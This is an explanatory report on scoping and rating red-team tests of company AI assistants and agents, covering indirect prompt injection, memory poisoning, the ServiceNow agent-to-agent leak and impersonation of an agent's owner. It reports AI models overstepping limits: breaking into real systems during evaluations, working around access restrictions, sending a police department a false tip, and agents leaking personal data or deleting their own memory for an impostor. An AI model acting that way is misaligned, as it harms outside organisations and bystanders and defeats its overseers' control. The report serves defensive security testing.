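# Red-teaming AI systems in companies: scoping, reporting and judging severity

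## Red-teaming an AI system inside a company: the basic terms

Red-teaming an AI system means attacking it with its owner's permission, to learn what a hostile or careless person could make it do, and then reporting the results to the owner. The practice comes from computer security, where companies have long paid people to break into their networks. The targets now include AI assistants and agents that companies have connected to their documents, mail and business software. Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). Outside firms sell the same service. The consultancy Kroll did more than 100 assessments with a generative AI component in 2025, according to its *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026).

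A red-team assessment produces a list of findings. Each finding consists of one weakness, the evidence for it, its consequence and, normally, a severity rating. Practitioners disagree most about the rating, and much of that disagreement comes from how AI systems work.

### The parts of a company AI system

The core of an AI system is a model, usually a large language model (LLM), which takes in text and produces a likely continuation. The company that deploys the model has rarely built it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on AI that different organisations often handle model training, deployment and application development. A tester who works for the deploying company is therefore usually testing another organisation's model inside the company's own software.

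The developer of that software writes a system prompt, which is text placed before every conversation that sets out the assistant's job and limits. Many systems also have a document store. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the software searches the store for passages relevant to the user's question and gives them to the model before it answers. One of Kroll's clients, an online pharmacy, uses RAG to answer customers' questions about drugs from the fact sheets that accompany prescriptions, with references to the relevant sheets.

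Tools let the system act. The model outputs a request, such as to send an email or query a database, and the surrounding software carries it out, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again until the task is finished. A model that takes actions this way is an agent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six national cyber agencies issued together, adds memory and planning workflows to the list of parts. In a multi-agent system, several agents pass messages or delegate tasks to one another. Reed Smith's *Interagency AI agent guidance*, a law firm's summary of the same document, points out that each agent has its own model, inputs, tools, permissions, data sources and memory.

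User identities and logs are easier to overlook. Every tool call runs under an account. If that account belongs to the employee who is asking, the assistant can reach only what that employee can reach. It may instead be a service account with much wider access. Red Hat, the software company, warns that if a model has broad, always-on credentials, the filters around it become "brittle policy overlays". *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advises owners to log enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. It singles out failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack over several tries.

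How much damage an attack can do depends heavily on these connections. Kroll assessed a telephone support agent that checked callers' identities by asking about their past transactions and could then reset their passwords. The agent needed access to both the transaction history and password resets, so a successful attack could have exposed a customer's purchases and given the attacker control of the account. Bullwinkel and colleagues make the same point about a single model, which can do little harm when it helps with creative writing but more when it summarises patient records.

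### Instructions and data in one stream

When an employee asks an assistant to summarise an email, the software combines the system prompt, the employee's request and the body of the email into one input. The model processes this input as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the output one token at a time. Nothing in this process limits instructions to the system prompt and the employee's request, so an instruction in the email can shape the output just as the employee's request does. NIST attributes many of the security weaknesses in LLM applications to this lack of separation between instructions and data.

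NIST also compares the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous. Databases distinguish commands from data, and programmers fixed SQL injection by enforcing that distinction with parameterised queries, which prevent the database engine from ever interpreting the visitor's input as an instruction. An LLM has no such distinction to enforce, "only ever 'next token'", and he concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixed.

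Developers try to keep the sources of text separate by wrapping each part of the input in tags that mark it as coming from the system, the user or a tool. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) measures how much those tags affect the way a model interprets text. The researchers used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to score how strongly a model registered a passage as its own step-by-step reasoning. Text in the style of such reasoning scored 85% on average under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% under tags that marked it as the user's words. The score depended on the style and barely on the tags, which is a problem because attackers can choose the style of their text even though the provider controls the tags.

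Models may get better at separating instructions from data. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) describes several attempts, including training that teaches a model to rank system instructions above user instructions and both above data. The best test result was a success rate of around 95%, which Red Hat considers too low for any sort of reliability. Bullwinkel and colleagues are more hopeful about the long run. They expect software makers to largely contain prompt injection without eliminating it, as they have done with the buffer overflow, a memory flaw. That forecast is closer to David C's than it first looks, because both rely on safeguards in the system around the model. A company can often fix a finding of this kind by removing a permission, even though the model remains just as susceptible.

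### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions that make the model do something its developer didn't intend, perhaps to extract the system prompt or misuse a tool.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into material that the model will later read, such as a web page, a shared document or an email, and the model follows them as if they were legitimate. The attacker may have no access to the system. Microsoft calls this technique a cross-prompt injection attack. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV so that the recruiter's screening software approves the application. NIST observes that the person harmed is often the system's own user. Kroll remarks of a similar example that the user did nothing risky.

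A jailbreak is input that makes a model produce content its developer trained or told it to refuse, such as help with a crime. The harm lies in the content, even if no company data is moved.

Specialists disagree about how to classify jailbreaking and prompt injection. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (January 2024), the software developer Simon Willison objected that an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy treated jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection, which he considered a misclassification. The 2025 edition partly addresses his objection by placing jailbreaks and direct prompt injection under "direct prompting attacks". It also lists jailbreaking among the techniques that an indirect attacker can use. That seems right, because "jailbreak" refers to the result of an attack and "injection" to its route, so one attack can be both. The distinction matters in practice because an employee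 who gets the office assistant to tell an offensive joke and a stranger who obtains a contract from it present the company with very different problems, even if both exploited the same weakness in the model.

### Four ways of testing

A company that wants to know whether one particular system is secure will usually buy a penetration test. NIST's glossary entry *penetration testing* describes assessors who try to circumvent or defeat a system's security features, typically under specific constraints. The purpose is to gain assurance in the system's security, according to NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing*. NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* defines the customer as the organisation that contracts with the testing company. The customer receives a report and a full risk assessment, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Meet the Hackers* (2022).

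A traditional red-team exercise tests the organisation as well as the machine. NIST describes it as a simulated attempt to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes under real-world conditions. The organisation commissions this attack on itself. At the Ministry of Defence, the attackers may use phishing or walk into a building, and the defending staff do not always know about the exercise in advance. The attackers try to get in by whatever means work and do not try to list every weakness. The organisation learns how well its people detect and respond to an attack, which it could not learn from a list of flaws in one application.

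In a bug bounty, the organisation that owns the system invites outside researchers to look for flaws. According to NCC Group's *Pentesting v Red Teaming v Bug Bounty*, researchers send in reports, and the organisation validates and sorts them and pays for the ones it accepts. The owner gets separate reports but no systematic account of what has been tested. At the Ministry of Defence, the payment rises with severity, so a dispute over whether a flaw is moderate or critical also affects how much the researcher is paid.

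A benchmark is a published, fixed set of test inputs that anyone with access to a model can run to get a score. It has no client in the sense described above. Bullwinkel and colleagues value benchmarks because they make it easy to compare models on the same data, but insist that red-teaming is a different activity. A benchmark measures kinds of harm that its makers already had in mind. Red-teaming takes far more human effort, but it can find new kinds of harm and test a product in the setting where people will use it. A model's good benchmark score is weak evidence of whether one company's assistant, with that company's permissions, will leak a document.

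The AI industry uses "red-teaming" more loosely than NIST does. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that the term covers everything from security assessments with penetration testing to evaluations of only a product's generative AI features. Their own team examines particular products, identifies the risks and leaves the repairs to the product teams. In the older vocabulary, this is closer to penetration testing. The team also plays ordinary users who run into a failure without meaning harm, which neither older definition mentions. A buyer should therefore ask what a proposed "AI red team" will deliver before assuming that it includes a test of the company's defenders.

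### Severity, likelihood and risk

Suppose a filing cabinet full of payroll records has a broken lock. If someone opens it, every employee's salary and bank details get out. That consequence is the severity, and it is the same wherever the cabinet stands. The likelihood is the probability that someone will open it in a given period, such as a year. It is low in a back office that only payroll staff enter and high in the reception area. Risk combines severity and likelihood for this company, so moving the cabinet to reception raises the risk without changing the severity. A cabinet of blank forms in reception would have a high likelihood of being opened but hardly any severity.

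In practice, many severity ratings also take account of how easy a flaw is to exploit. An easily exploited flaw then rates as more severe than a harder one that would do the same harm, so the severity figure includes something close to likelihood. Readers often mistake that figure for the risk itself. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), which explains the most widely used scoring system for software flaws, warns that its base score measures severity and that nobody should use it alone to assess risk. A flaw can also rank high as a risk without many recorded incidents. The non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) again ranked prompt injection the top security risk for LLM applications in August 2026, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes the number of recorded incidents as relatively low.

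Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a further difficulty with AI systems. Ordinary security flaws are usually reproducible, explainable and easy to rate, but a prompt that produces a harmful response once may not do so again. They were writing about harmful content, but the same randomness affects a model that reads email.

### The mailbox case

In an invented example, a company has an assistant that reads a shared mailbox, searches the company's internal documents and can send email. Anyone outside the company can write to the mailbox. During an authorised assessment, the testers email it from an outside address, including text in the body meant to influence the assistant. They then run 40 trials, each starting when an employee asks the assistant for a summary. In 6 trials (15%), the assistant sends an internal document to the outside sender.

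This is indirect prompt injection. The attacker is the outside sender, and the employee is a bystander who made a routine request. The case closely resembles an example Bullwinkel and colleagues use to explain their method, in which a scammer's email causes an email-summarising assistant to output a malicious link. The victim in that example still has to click the link, whereas in the mailbox case the document is gone before anyone could notice.

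The company's design choices contributed as much as the model did. Red Hat repeats a rule of thumb that the worst problems arise when one agent combines untrusted input, access to sensitive systems, and the ability to change something or send data out. This assistant has all three. David C repeats a simple remedy that others had proposed, which is to cut the assistant's privileges to those of the person whose text it is processing. A stranger who writes to the mailbox has no right to search the document store, so the assistant would not be able to search it while handling the stranger's email.

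Competent assessors could accept the same 40 trials as accurate and still disagree about whether the company has found a critical flaw, a moderate one, or a known property of the model. One assessor might call the flaw critical because a stranger with no account or password obtained an internal document, and the employee made no mistake. David C's way of gauging impact, which assumes the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools, supports this reading. Another might call it moderate because the attack failed in 34 of the 40 trials, it depends on an employee asking for a summary, and nobody yet knows how sensitive the documents within reach are. The model's supplier might answer that susceptibility to injected instructions is a familiar limitation of language models that no supplier can yet remove, and that the company chose to connect the model to both a public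 mailbox and a private archive.

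## Setting the scope and the rules of a test

The assessors' argument about the mailbox assistant rests on the results of 40 trials. A different test plan could have produced different facts about the same assistant, or none worth reporting. Two sets of terms determine what a test can find before it starts, and one contract may contain both. The scope lists the systems the testers will examine and the harm they are looking for. The rules of engagement state what the testers may touch, how and when, and when they must stop.

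In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed industry exercises and the research literature to find out what scope, structure and criteria AI red teams were using. They concluded that red-teaming may be valuable but that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". They also wrote a set of questions for planning a test. Three guides now cover much of that planning: OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), and *AI security testing*, part of OWASP AI Exchange's online reference on AI security.

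### The harm to test for

Bullwinkel and colleagues plan an operation by first considering what harm it might uncover. They anticipate this harm by asking what the system can do and where people use it, then work backwards to the paths an attacker could take. In their experience, a team that starts this way is more likely to find something connected to a real-world risk than one that starts from attack techniques.

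The mailbox assistant's owner might worry about an internal document reaching an outsider. This can happen only if the assistant reads the outsider's text, searches the archive and sends mail, so the test has to include all three functions. The owner might also worry about an employee paying a false invoice because of a distorted summary. That can happen without the archive or the sending tool, and a team that looked only for leaked documents could miss it.

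A model's abilities affect which attacks are worth trying. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a small model may be unable to interpret instructions in an encoding such as base64, so testing it with encoded attacks would probably waste time. A larger model may interpret and follow them. In their tests of Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the larger ones were generally better at following users' instructions, which may also make them easier to jailbreak. A company that upgrades its model should therefore be wary of reusing its old list of attacks.

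If a company has many AI systems, OWASP recommends starting with those that handle sensitive data, face customers or trigger business actions. It also suggests that internal applications might be less risky than external ones. That suggestion would mislead the owner of the mailbox assistant, because anyone can send an email that the assistant will read, even though only employees use it.

Testers can't choose which harms to test for on their own, because they rarely know how much a leaked document would harm the business. AISI Japan has the attack planner work with the system's managers, domain experts and the risk management department. The group develops attack scenarios and concentrates on those that are likely to succeed and would significantly affect the business.

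### The system boundary

OWASP divides a test into four parts:

- **Model:** the model in isolation, including its biases, its resistance to attack and the security of its development.
- **Implementation:** the protections and data around the model, such as the system prompt, the filters and the documents it retrieves.
- **System:** the rest of the deployed software, including tool permissions, ordinary components and code from suppliers.
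- **Runtime:** what happens when people and other agents use the system, such as staff trusting its output too much or a bad output spreading into a later business process.

The leak in the mailbox case involves every part. An employee's routine request starts the sequence, the model follows the outsider's text, no filter catches it, and the assistant has permission to search and send. Testing the model alone could show only that it follows such text. OWASP therefore advises testers to check whether weaknesses they find in the model also appear in the complete system.

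Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn against the opposite mistake of concentrating on the model and ignoring the databases, filters and cloud services around it. In one operation, they tested a video-processing application that used generative AI and found a flaw in an outdated version of FFmpeg, a video-processing component. The flaw could have given an attacker access to internal resources, so the owner updated the component and isolated it from the network. Similarly, OWASP reports that the exploits of Microsoft's Copilot presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2024 mostly took advantage of weak search permissions. A scope limited to "the AI" could have excluded both problems.

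Testers need a description of the system to set the scope of the test. AISI Japan suggests collecting configuration and network diagrams, use cases, the system prompt, the filters on input and output, the data the system handles and the results of earlier red-teaming. This can also reveal gaps in the owner's knowledge of the system before testing starts, for example if nobody can produce a diagram showing which documents the assistant can reach.

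### The attacker's position, accounts and test data

The scope should state what the imagined attacker knows and can access at the start. In a black-box test, the testers know only what an outsider would know. In a grey-box test, they also get some inside information, such as the system prompt. An assumed-breach test gives them access that a real attacker would first have to gain, such as an employee's account. OWASP thinks grey-box and assumed-breach tests may be more useful for AI systems that are deeply integrated into a company's processes.

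These shortcuts save time but limit what the testers can conclude. If they start with an employee's account, they can learn what a dishonest employee could do with the mailbox assistant, but they can't claim that a stranger could do the same. Giving them the system prompt distorts the results less, because an attacker might obtain or guess much of it. OWASP AI Exchange goes further and tells testers to always assume that attackers know the attack inputs in the test set. For indirect injection, it says, the likelihood then depends on whether the attacker can get the text into the data unnoticed. An attacker can do this to the mailbox assistant by sending one email.

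AISI Japan has the team issue test accounts, grant access rights and arrange log collection before the attacks begin. An account with too few or too many permissions can distort the result. If the test account cannot open contracts, the assistant will never leak one, even if an email can easily steer it. An administrator's account may expose documents that the assistant could never reach for ordinary staff. A better choice is an account with the permissions of a typical user, perhaps with a second one modelled on someone in finance.

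Fake documents with unique markers let the testers trace a leak without exposing real information. They should be stored in the same folders as the real documents, with the same permissions. Someone who knows the business still has to tell the testers what else is in those folders. Otherwise the report will prove that a document can leak, but the owner won't be able to judge how much that matters.

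### Versions, settings and the missing tool

A test result applies only to the configuration tested. OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to use the same model versions, prompts, tools, permissions and settings as in production. It also tells them to send their inputs through the system's normal entry point, so that the test includes the filters. Testers should record all of this, because a later change to the model or the system prompt could make the result obsolete.

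Suppose the mailbox assistant's owner worries about documents leaving the company and removes the sending tool for the test. The testers run the same 40 trials, and the assistant sends nothing because it can't. They report a few odd summaries and perhaps some searches that the employee never asked for, and rate the problem as minor. The assistant then goes back into service with its sending tool and the leak still there, even though everyone involved may have been honest and competent.

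The owner has safer ways to keep sending within the scope:

| Sending during the test | What the trials can show | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Tool removed | Distorted summaries and unrequested searches | Whether a document would leave |
| Substitute tool that records requests and delivers nothing | Whether the assistant tries to send a document, and which one | Whether the company's mail controls would stop it |
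| Real tool, with fake documents and an address the testers control | Whether a document arrives | How sensitive the real documents are |

The substitute tool suits the early trials, when nobody knows what the assistant will do. A few trials with the real tool can then confirm the result.

The OWASP AI Exchange recommends two precautions that would have exposed the problem with the first version of the test. Testers should confirm that the system works under normal conditions before they attack it. An assistant that can't send an ordinary email in the test set-up can't send a stolen document either, so its failure to send one is no evidence of security. Testers should also agree on minimum coverage in advance and report what they didn't test. In the first version, the testers would then have had to report that they hadn't tested whether documents could leave by email, rather than that no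 documents left.

### Permission from outside providers

The company can authorise attacks only on what it controls. The mailbox assistant may depend on a model supplier, a cloud host and an email provider, each with its own terms. OWASP's rules of engagement include stakeholders' permission, and it advises companies to have legal and contractual safeguards when they deal with third-party AI systems. The testers should see each provider's consent, or its published policy on security testing, before they start. If a provider refuses, the report should record that part of the system as untested.

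AISI Japan also recommends telling other people inside the company about the test's content, schedule and possible effects. If necessary, the team can ask them to pause monitoring, exempt the test from it or ignore the alerts, because a test may fill the logs with alarms.

Switching off monitoring during a test can change how a successful attack is judged. OWASP AI Exchange allows an owner to accept such an attack if it triggers an alert and the response would come quickly enough to limit the harm. With monitoring off, the testers can't know whether an alert would have appeared. It would be better to leave monitoring on and tell the security staff which alerts belong to the test. The company would then learn whether the attack triggers an alert, though not how the staff would react to a surprise attack.

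### What counts as success

OWASP asks for objectives and success criteria before testing begins, and warns that a yes or no may not be enough. Models vary from one run to the next, so the criteria have to separate ordinary variation from a security failure. For the mailbox assistant, success could mean that a marked document reaches an address outside the company. A strangely worded summary would not count towards that objective, though the testers might report it under another. The agreement also has to set the number of trials.

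In OWASP AI Exchange, a system fails a test if the severity of the harm is unacceptable given how likely the attack is. Before the test, the testers also set aside attacks whose risk the owner would accept. This saves effort, but it means that what gets tested depends on the owner's tolerance for risk. If the owner considers the archive harmless, the testers might not test for document leaks, and there would be no results to show the owner otherwise. OWASP AI Exchange has the testers keep the discarded attacks in case the owner's tolerance changes. By its own rule on coverage, the report would also list these attacks as untested.

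The engagement itself also needs a measure of success. OWASP mentions the number and severity of vulnerabilities, but considers the real measure to be whether the team effectively tested the agreed uses and attack scenarios. That is the sounder basis for judging a supplier, because counting findings rewards testers for splitting one weakness into several and makes a thorough test of a secure system look like a waste of money.

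### When to stop, and whom to call

OWASP's rules of engagement cover approved tools, data handling, monitoring of the system's output, emergency procedures and ways to restore the system. AISI Japan has the team confirm an escalation route before the first attack, in case something breaks or the system behaves unexpectedly. If the testers discover a critical weakness, they report it immediately, without waiting for the final report.

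For the mailbox assistant, the testers might agree to stop if a real document leaves the company, or if the assistant writes to anyone except the test addresses or changes a record outside the test folders. The rules should name a person who has the authority to switch off the assistant and will answer the phone throughout the test, along with a deputy. The testers should also know which records to preserve, because restoring the system too quickly could erase evidence of what went wrong.

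### How the three procedures compare

OWASP's four parts describe where to look. The general procedures in the other two guides describe the order of work, which AISI Japan divides into three processes with 15 steps and OWASP AI Exchange into eight steps. OWASP also gives a sequence of activities, so the three are easiest to compare by stage:

| Stage | OWASP | AISI Japan | OWASP AI Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
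| Planning | Set scope and targets; gather tools and data; schedule the work | Approve, fund and staff the project; plan; prepare the environment; confirm escalation | Define objectives; understand the system; identify threats |
| Attack | Run the tests | Develop risk and attack scenarios; carry them out; keep records | Develop attack scenarios; run the tests |
| Afterwards | Report and debrief; pass risks to their managers; review methods; retest | Analyse and report; plan and make improvements; follow up | Assess the risk; prioritise and repair; retest |

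AISI Japan is the most helpful on internal organisation. A third of its steps come before anyone designs an attack, and they cover who proposes, approves and pays for the test. OWASP AI Exchange is stronger on technical conditions such as production settings and coverage. OWASP has the broadest list of harms, which includes bias, offensive content and misinformation as well as security. A company that only wants to know whether its mailbox leaks documents can leave out most of these harms, as long as it records the omission in the scope.

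A company could reasonably plan the project with the Japanese steps, use OWASP's four parts to check the boundary and take its test conditions from OWASP AI Exchange. The guides conflict very little, except on monitoring.

Their age is a bigger concern, because agents have become much more common in companies since early 2025. OWASP's page for its guide offers only version 1.0, from January 2025. AISI Japan published its guide in September 2024 and updated it in March 2025, in version 1.10, with lessons from trying the method on a system with retrieval. OWASP AI Exchange refers readers who are testing agents to a separate guide that it wrote with the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It also has its own four-part scheme for penetration tests of agents, which covers the model's reasoning, the tools, the infrastructure and the communication between agents. A supplier that promises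 to cover "all four OWASP layers" should explain which four it means.

### Live systems and copies

Testing a live system involves its real permissions, filters and data, but it can also cause real damage. Testing a copy limits the damage if the copy is properly isolated. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what happened when a supposedly isolated environment was connected to the internet.

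Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional organisation's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the environment. Anthropic later reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which models had broken into real systems, which belonged to three organisations. In four of those runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real website, and the model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The earliest incidents dated from April 2026, but Anthropic didn't find them until late July. The two organisations it had managed to contact by then had not noticed the break-ins.

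The instructions set no limits on where the model could look. Anthropic thinks the models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the instructions had clearly explained which systems were in scope. A human tester gets that information from the rules of engagement, and an automated attacker needs it too. Instructions can't be the only safeguard, though, because a model may not follow them. Anthropic also concluded that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

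A phone number is of limited use if an agent can do damage in seconds. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic stop the company introduced after the incidents. A classifier checks whether a model is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape from it or unexpectedly gaining internet access. If so, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

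Better isolation deals with only part of the problem. In a follow-up investigation, Anthropic found that the models tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that they were on the real internet, and were willing to take harmful actions while narrowly pursuing a task. It also signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to investigate the incidents.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes less dramatic behaviour on real websites. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and evaded the limits of a web-reading tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended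 actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that, in one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, saying that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description.

Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and the behaviour significantly less severe than in the July incidents. It withheld the organisations' names, partly to avoid exposing their weaknesses, so outsiders can't easily check that judgement. The company then cut off internet access for all its evaluations until it could guarantee control of its agents, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026).

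The police tip shows why a harmless-looking website can be a poor test target. Someone who never agreed to take part in the test may have to deal with whatever the assistant submits through a form on a live site. If the assistant needs the web, the company could give it copies of the relevant pages, or let it read live pages but block every submission. The software or the network has to enforce the block, because some of the models in Anthropic's report worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

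Complete isolation has a drawback, because a model may behave differently in a copy of the system. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar production situations. The tasks required agents to respond appropriately to warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six models did worse in the evaluations, although one might have expected them to behave best when they seemed to be under examination.

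Telling the models that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them what it was testing did, and the direction of the effect depended on whether the description was correct. Hsu and Arnesen didn't study emails from attackers, so their results don't show whether a copy of the mailbox assistant would leak more or less often than the original. The results do give testers a reason to avoid obvious clues, such as a folder named "secret test files". Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) makes the general point that a safety claim can't be sounder than the evaluation that supports it.

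## Testing systems that retrieve documents and systems with several agents

The mailbox assistant searches an archive before it answers, so its behaviour depends partly on documents that people wrote long before the test and on the permissions of the account that runs the search. If the company later divides the work among several agents, the system's behaviour will also depend on how those agents pass requests to one another. A scope that lists only "the assistant and its tools" doesn't specify which documents, account permissions or exchanges between agents the test covers.

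### Four facts about a document store

Before attacking a retrieval system, testers need to find out who can write to the document store, whose permissions govern a search, how long planted text stays in the store, and where the system's answers can go. They can ask the system's owner, but they should also check by experiment, because different people may look after the documents, the accounts and the search software.

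More people can often write to a document store than its owner expects. It might contain customers' complaints and suppliers' invoices as well as the company's own documents. If the software also indexes the mailbox, every stranger who has sent an email has written to the store. In its document on the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), a method for scoring flaws in agents, OWASP describes software of this design that retrieves a hostile email from the user's mailbox and treats it as trusted internal context. Business software also has many fields that were filled in by someone other than the agent's current user. Aaron Costello, who studied ServiceNow's agents for the security company AppOmni, offers the rule of thumb that an agent is particularly susceptible if its task involves reading such a field.

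A search may run with the permissions of the employee who asks, of a service account, or of the developer who built the agent. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a reporting agent inherits its developer's elevated permissions, and an ordinary business user gets confidential financial records by asking for data. Testers can check for this problem by putting a marked document in a folder that the test account can't open and then asking the assistant about it. If the software copies documents into a search index, they should also withdraw access to an original and check whether its contents still appear in answers.

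Planted text can outlast the conversation that introduced it. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, describes an attack by Microsoft's AI red team on an email assistant that used RAG to recall earlier interactions and had tools for writing to its own memory. The red team used commands in an otherwise benign email to corrupt that memory. According to Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), one successful injection is enough, because the agent carries the planted instructions into later sessions. OWASP adds that such text can lie dormant until particular conditions arise.

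A tester who reads only the first reply could miss an attack that takes effect later. It is better to plant the hostile instructions in an email, end the session, and return later from a different account. The testers should then delete the email and try again, since a copy may survive in the index or in the assistant's memory. They also need to know where copies survive so that they can remove them, or the test will leave hostile instructions in a working system.

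The last fact to establish is where the system can send or write its answers. The mailbox assistant can send data out of the company by email. An agent might also write its answer into a customer record, a shared calendar or a support ticket. If the attacker can read any of these, the attack can succeed without anything leaving the company's systems.

### Broken permissions and misled models

A retrieval system can reveal something it shouldn't for two reasons. The software may have given the user a document they had no right to read, which is a flaw in access control. Or it may have correctly retrieved a document the user was allowed to read, but planted text led the model to misuse it.

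When a test with planted text returns a restricted document, the cause may be faulty permissions or a model misusing legitimate access. Testers can usually tell which by repeating the request from the same account without the planted text. If the document still comes back, the permissions are broken and no attacker was needed. If it doesn't, the testers should check whether the account that ran the search had the right to read it. If the account had no such right, the injection has exposed a flaw in the permissions; otherwise, the model misused legitimate access.

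Permission errors and misled models need separate entries in the report because the repairs differ. An administrator can correct a permission and confirm the fix with a few checks. A misled model may leak data on some attempts and not on others, so a retest takes many more trials. The remedy may be to remove a tool or narrow the search. A company that labels both problems "prompt injection" might buy a better filter and leave the archive open to all its staff.

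A model's refusals can also look like access control. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents in a live laboratory. One agent managed its owner's mailbox, which contained planted personal details. It refused when someone other than the owner asked directly for a social security number, but when that person asked for the full email, it disclosed the number along with bank and medical details. The software had no rule to stop a stranger from reading the mailbox through the agent, so the only barrier was the model's response to the wording of the request. A better-trained model would leak less often, but the software would still lack that rule.

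The two explanations are hardest to tell apart when one agent asks another for help. OWASP describes an agent that lacks permission to read some data and gets a more privileged agent to fetch it. Security specialists call the privileged agent a "confused deputy" because it uses its authority on behalf of an agent that lacks it. Each agent stays within its own permissions, so checking them separately finds nothing wrong.

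### The ServiceNow case

Costello found a working example in ServiceNow, which makes software that companies use to handle internal requests such as IT support tickets. Its Now Assist product includes agents that can find one another and share a task. The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI agents can be tricked* (2025) reported his results in November.

Costello created a user who could open tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. This user put instructions in the description of a new ticket. An administrator then had an agent process the ticket. The agent was meant to read and summarise tickets, but it called a second agent that could edit records, and the contents of a restricted ticket appeared in the attacker's ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a user the administrator role and, where email was enabled,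 to send records outside the company.

Now Assist fetches records with tools rather than through a classic document search, but the four facts explain the result well. Anyone who could open a ticket could write to the store. By default, the agents used the privileges of the person who started the interaction, in this case an administrator. The planted text was part of an ordinary ticket and would stay there until an agent read it. The answer could go into any record the second agent could edit, including one the attacker could read.

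Running the agent with its user's own permissions offered no protection here, because the victim was the person with the privileges. This setup is normally sensible because employees can't use the agent to see anything they couldn't already open. David C's remedy, which cuts an agent's privileges to those of the person whose text it is processing, would have stopped the agent from opening the restricted ticket.

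ServiceNow's security staff confirmed to Costello that the behaviour was intended, and updated the documentation. The Hacker News quotes him as saying that it "isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior", and he found it alarming for that reason. By default, the platform put agents published to the same channel in one team and made them discoverable, often without users realising. A customer who never chose those settings could still lose the contents of a restricted ticket. The vendor may decide not to change its product because the behaviour is intended, but the customer still has to decide how severe the finding is. AppOmni has a commercial interest, since it sells a product that monitors agents for this kind of behaviour, but customers can check the settings themselves.

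Testers with a narrow scope could have missed the leak in several ways. Those who logged in only as the low-privileged user would have seen the access rules work, and those who examined only the summarising agent would have found that it couldn't edit records. If the agreed measure of success was data leaving the company, even a complete test could have recorded the attack as a failure, because the text only moved from one ticket to another. To find the leak, testers needed to use two accounts, examine both agents, and count access by an unauthorised reader inside the company as a success.

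Costello's main recommendations are to have a person approve each use of a powerful tool and to put agents with different duties in separate teams. Human approval may be less reliable than it sounds. Over a year of testing deployed agents, Microsoft's red team could bypass it more consistently than it could exploit any other failure. Sometimes reviewers approved requests out of fatigue because they had seen so many, and sometimes the attack consisted of small steps that each looked harmless. Separate teams don't depend on anyone's attention. As Costello acknowledges, they don't prevent the injection, but they limit what a misled agent can get other agents to do. A tester should include the approval step in the scope and test it on the people who normally approve requests.

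### Identity, authority and trust between agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, six agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, and had their own memory, email accounts and access to the chat service Discord. They could also run commands on their machines and edit their own instructions, which is more freedom than a careful company would allow. Shapira and colleagues wanted to find out whether serious failures could occur and did not measure how often they would, so their cases are good evidence of what to test for but can't be used to estimate likelihood.

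Testers should first check how an agent establishes who is giving it instructions. In one test, a researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of an agent's owner. In a channel where the agent had already spoken with the researcher, it noticed that the user ID was different and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, it accepted the name and followed instructions to delete its memory and settings files and give the impostor administrative access. Several researchers had failed to impersonate the owner before someone found this route. Testers should therefore try a false identity through every channel an agent uses, in new conversations as well as old ones.

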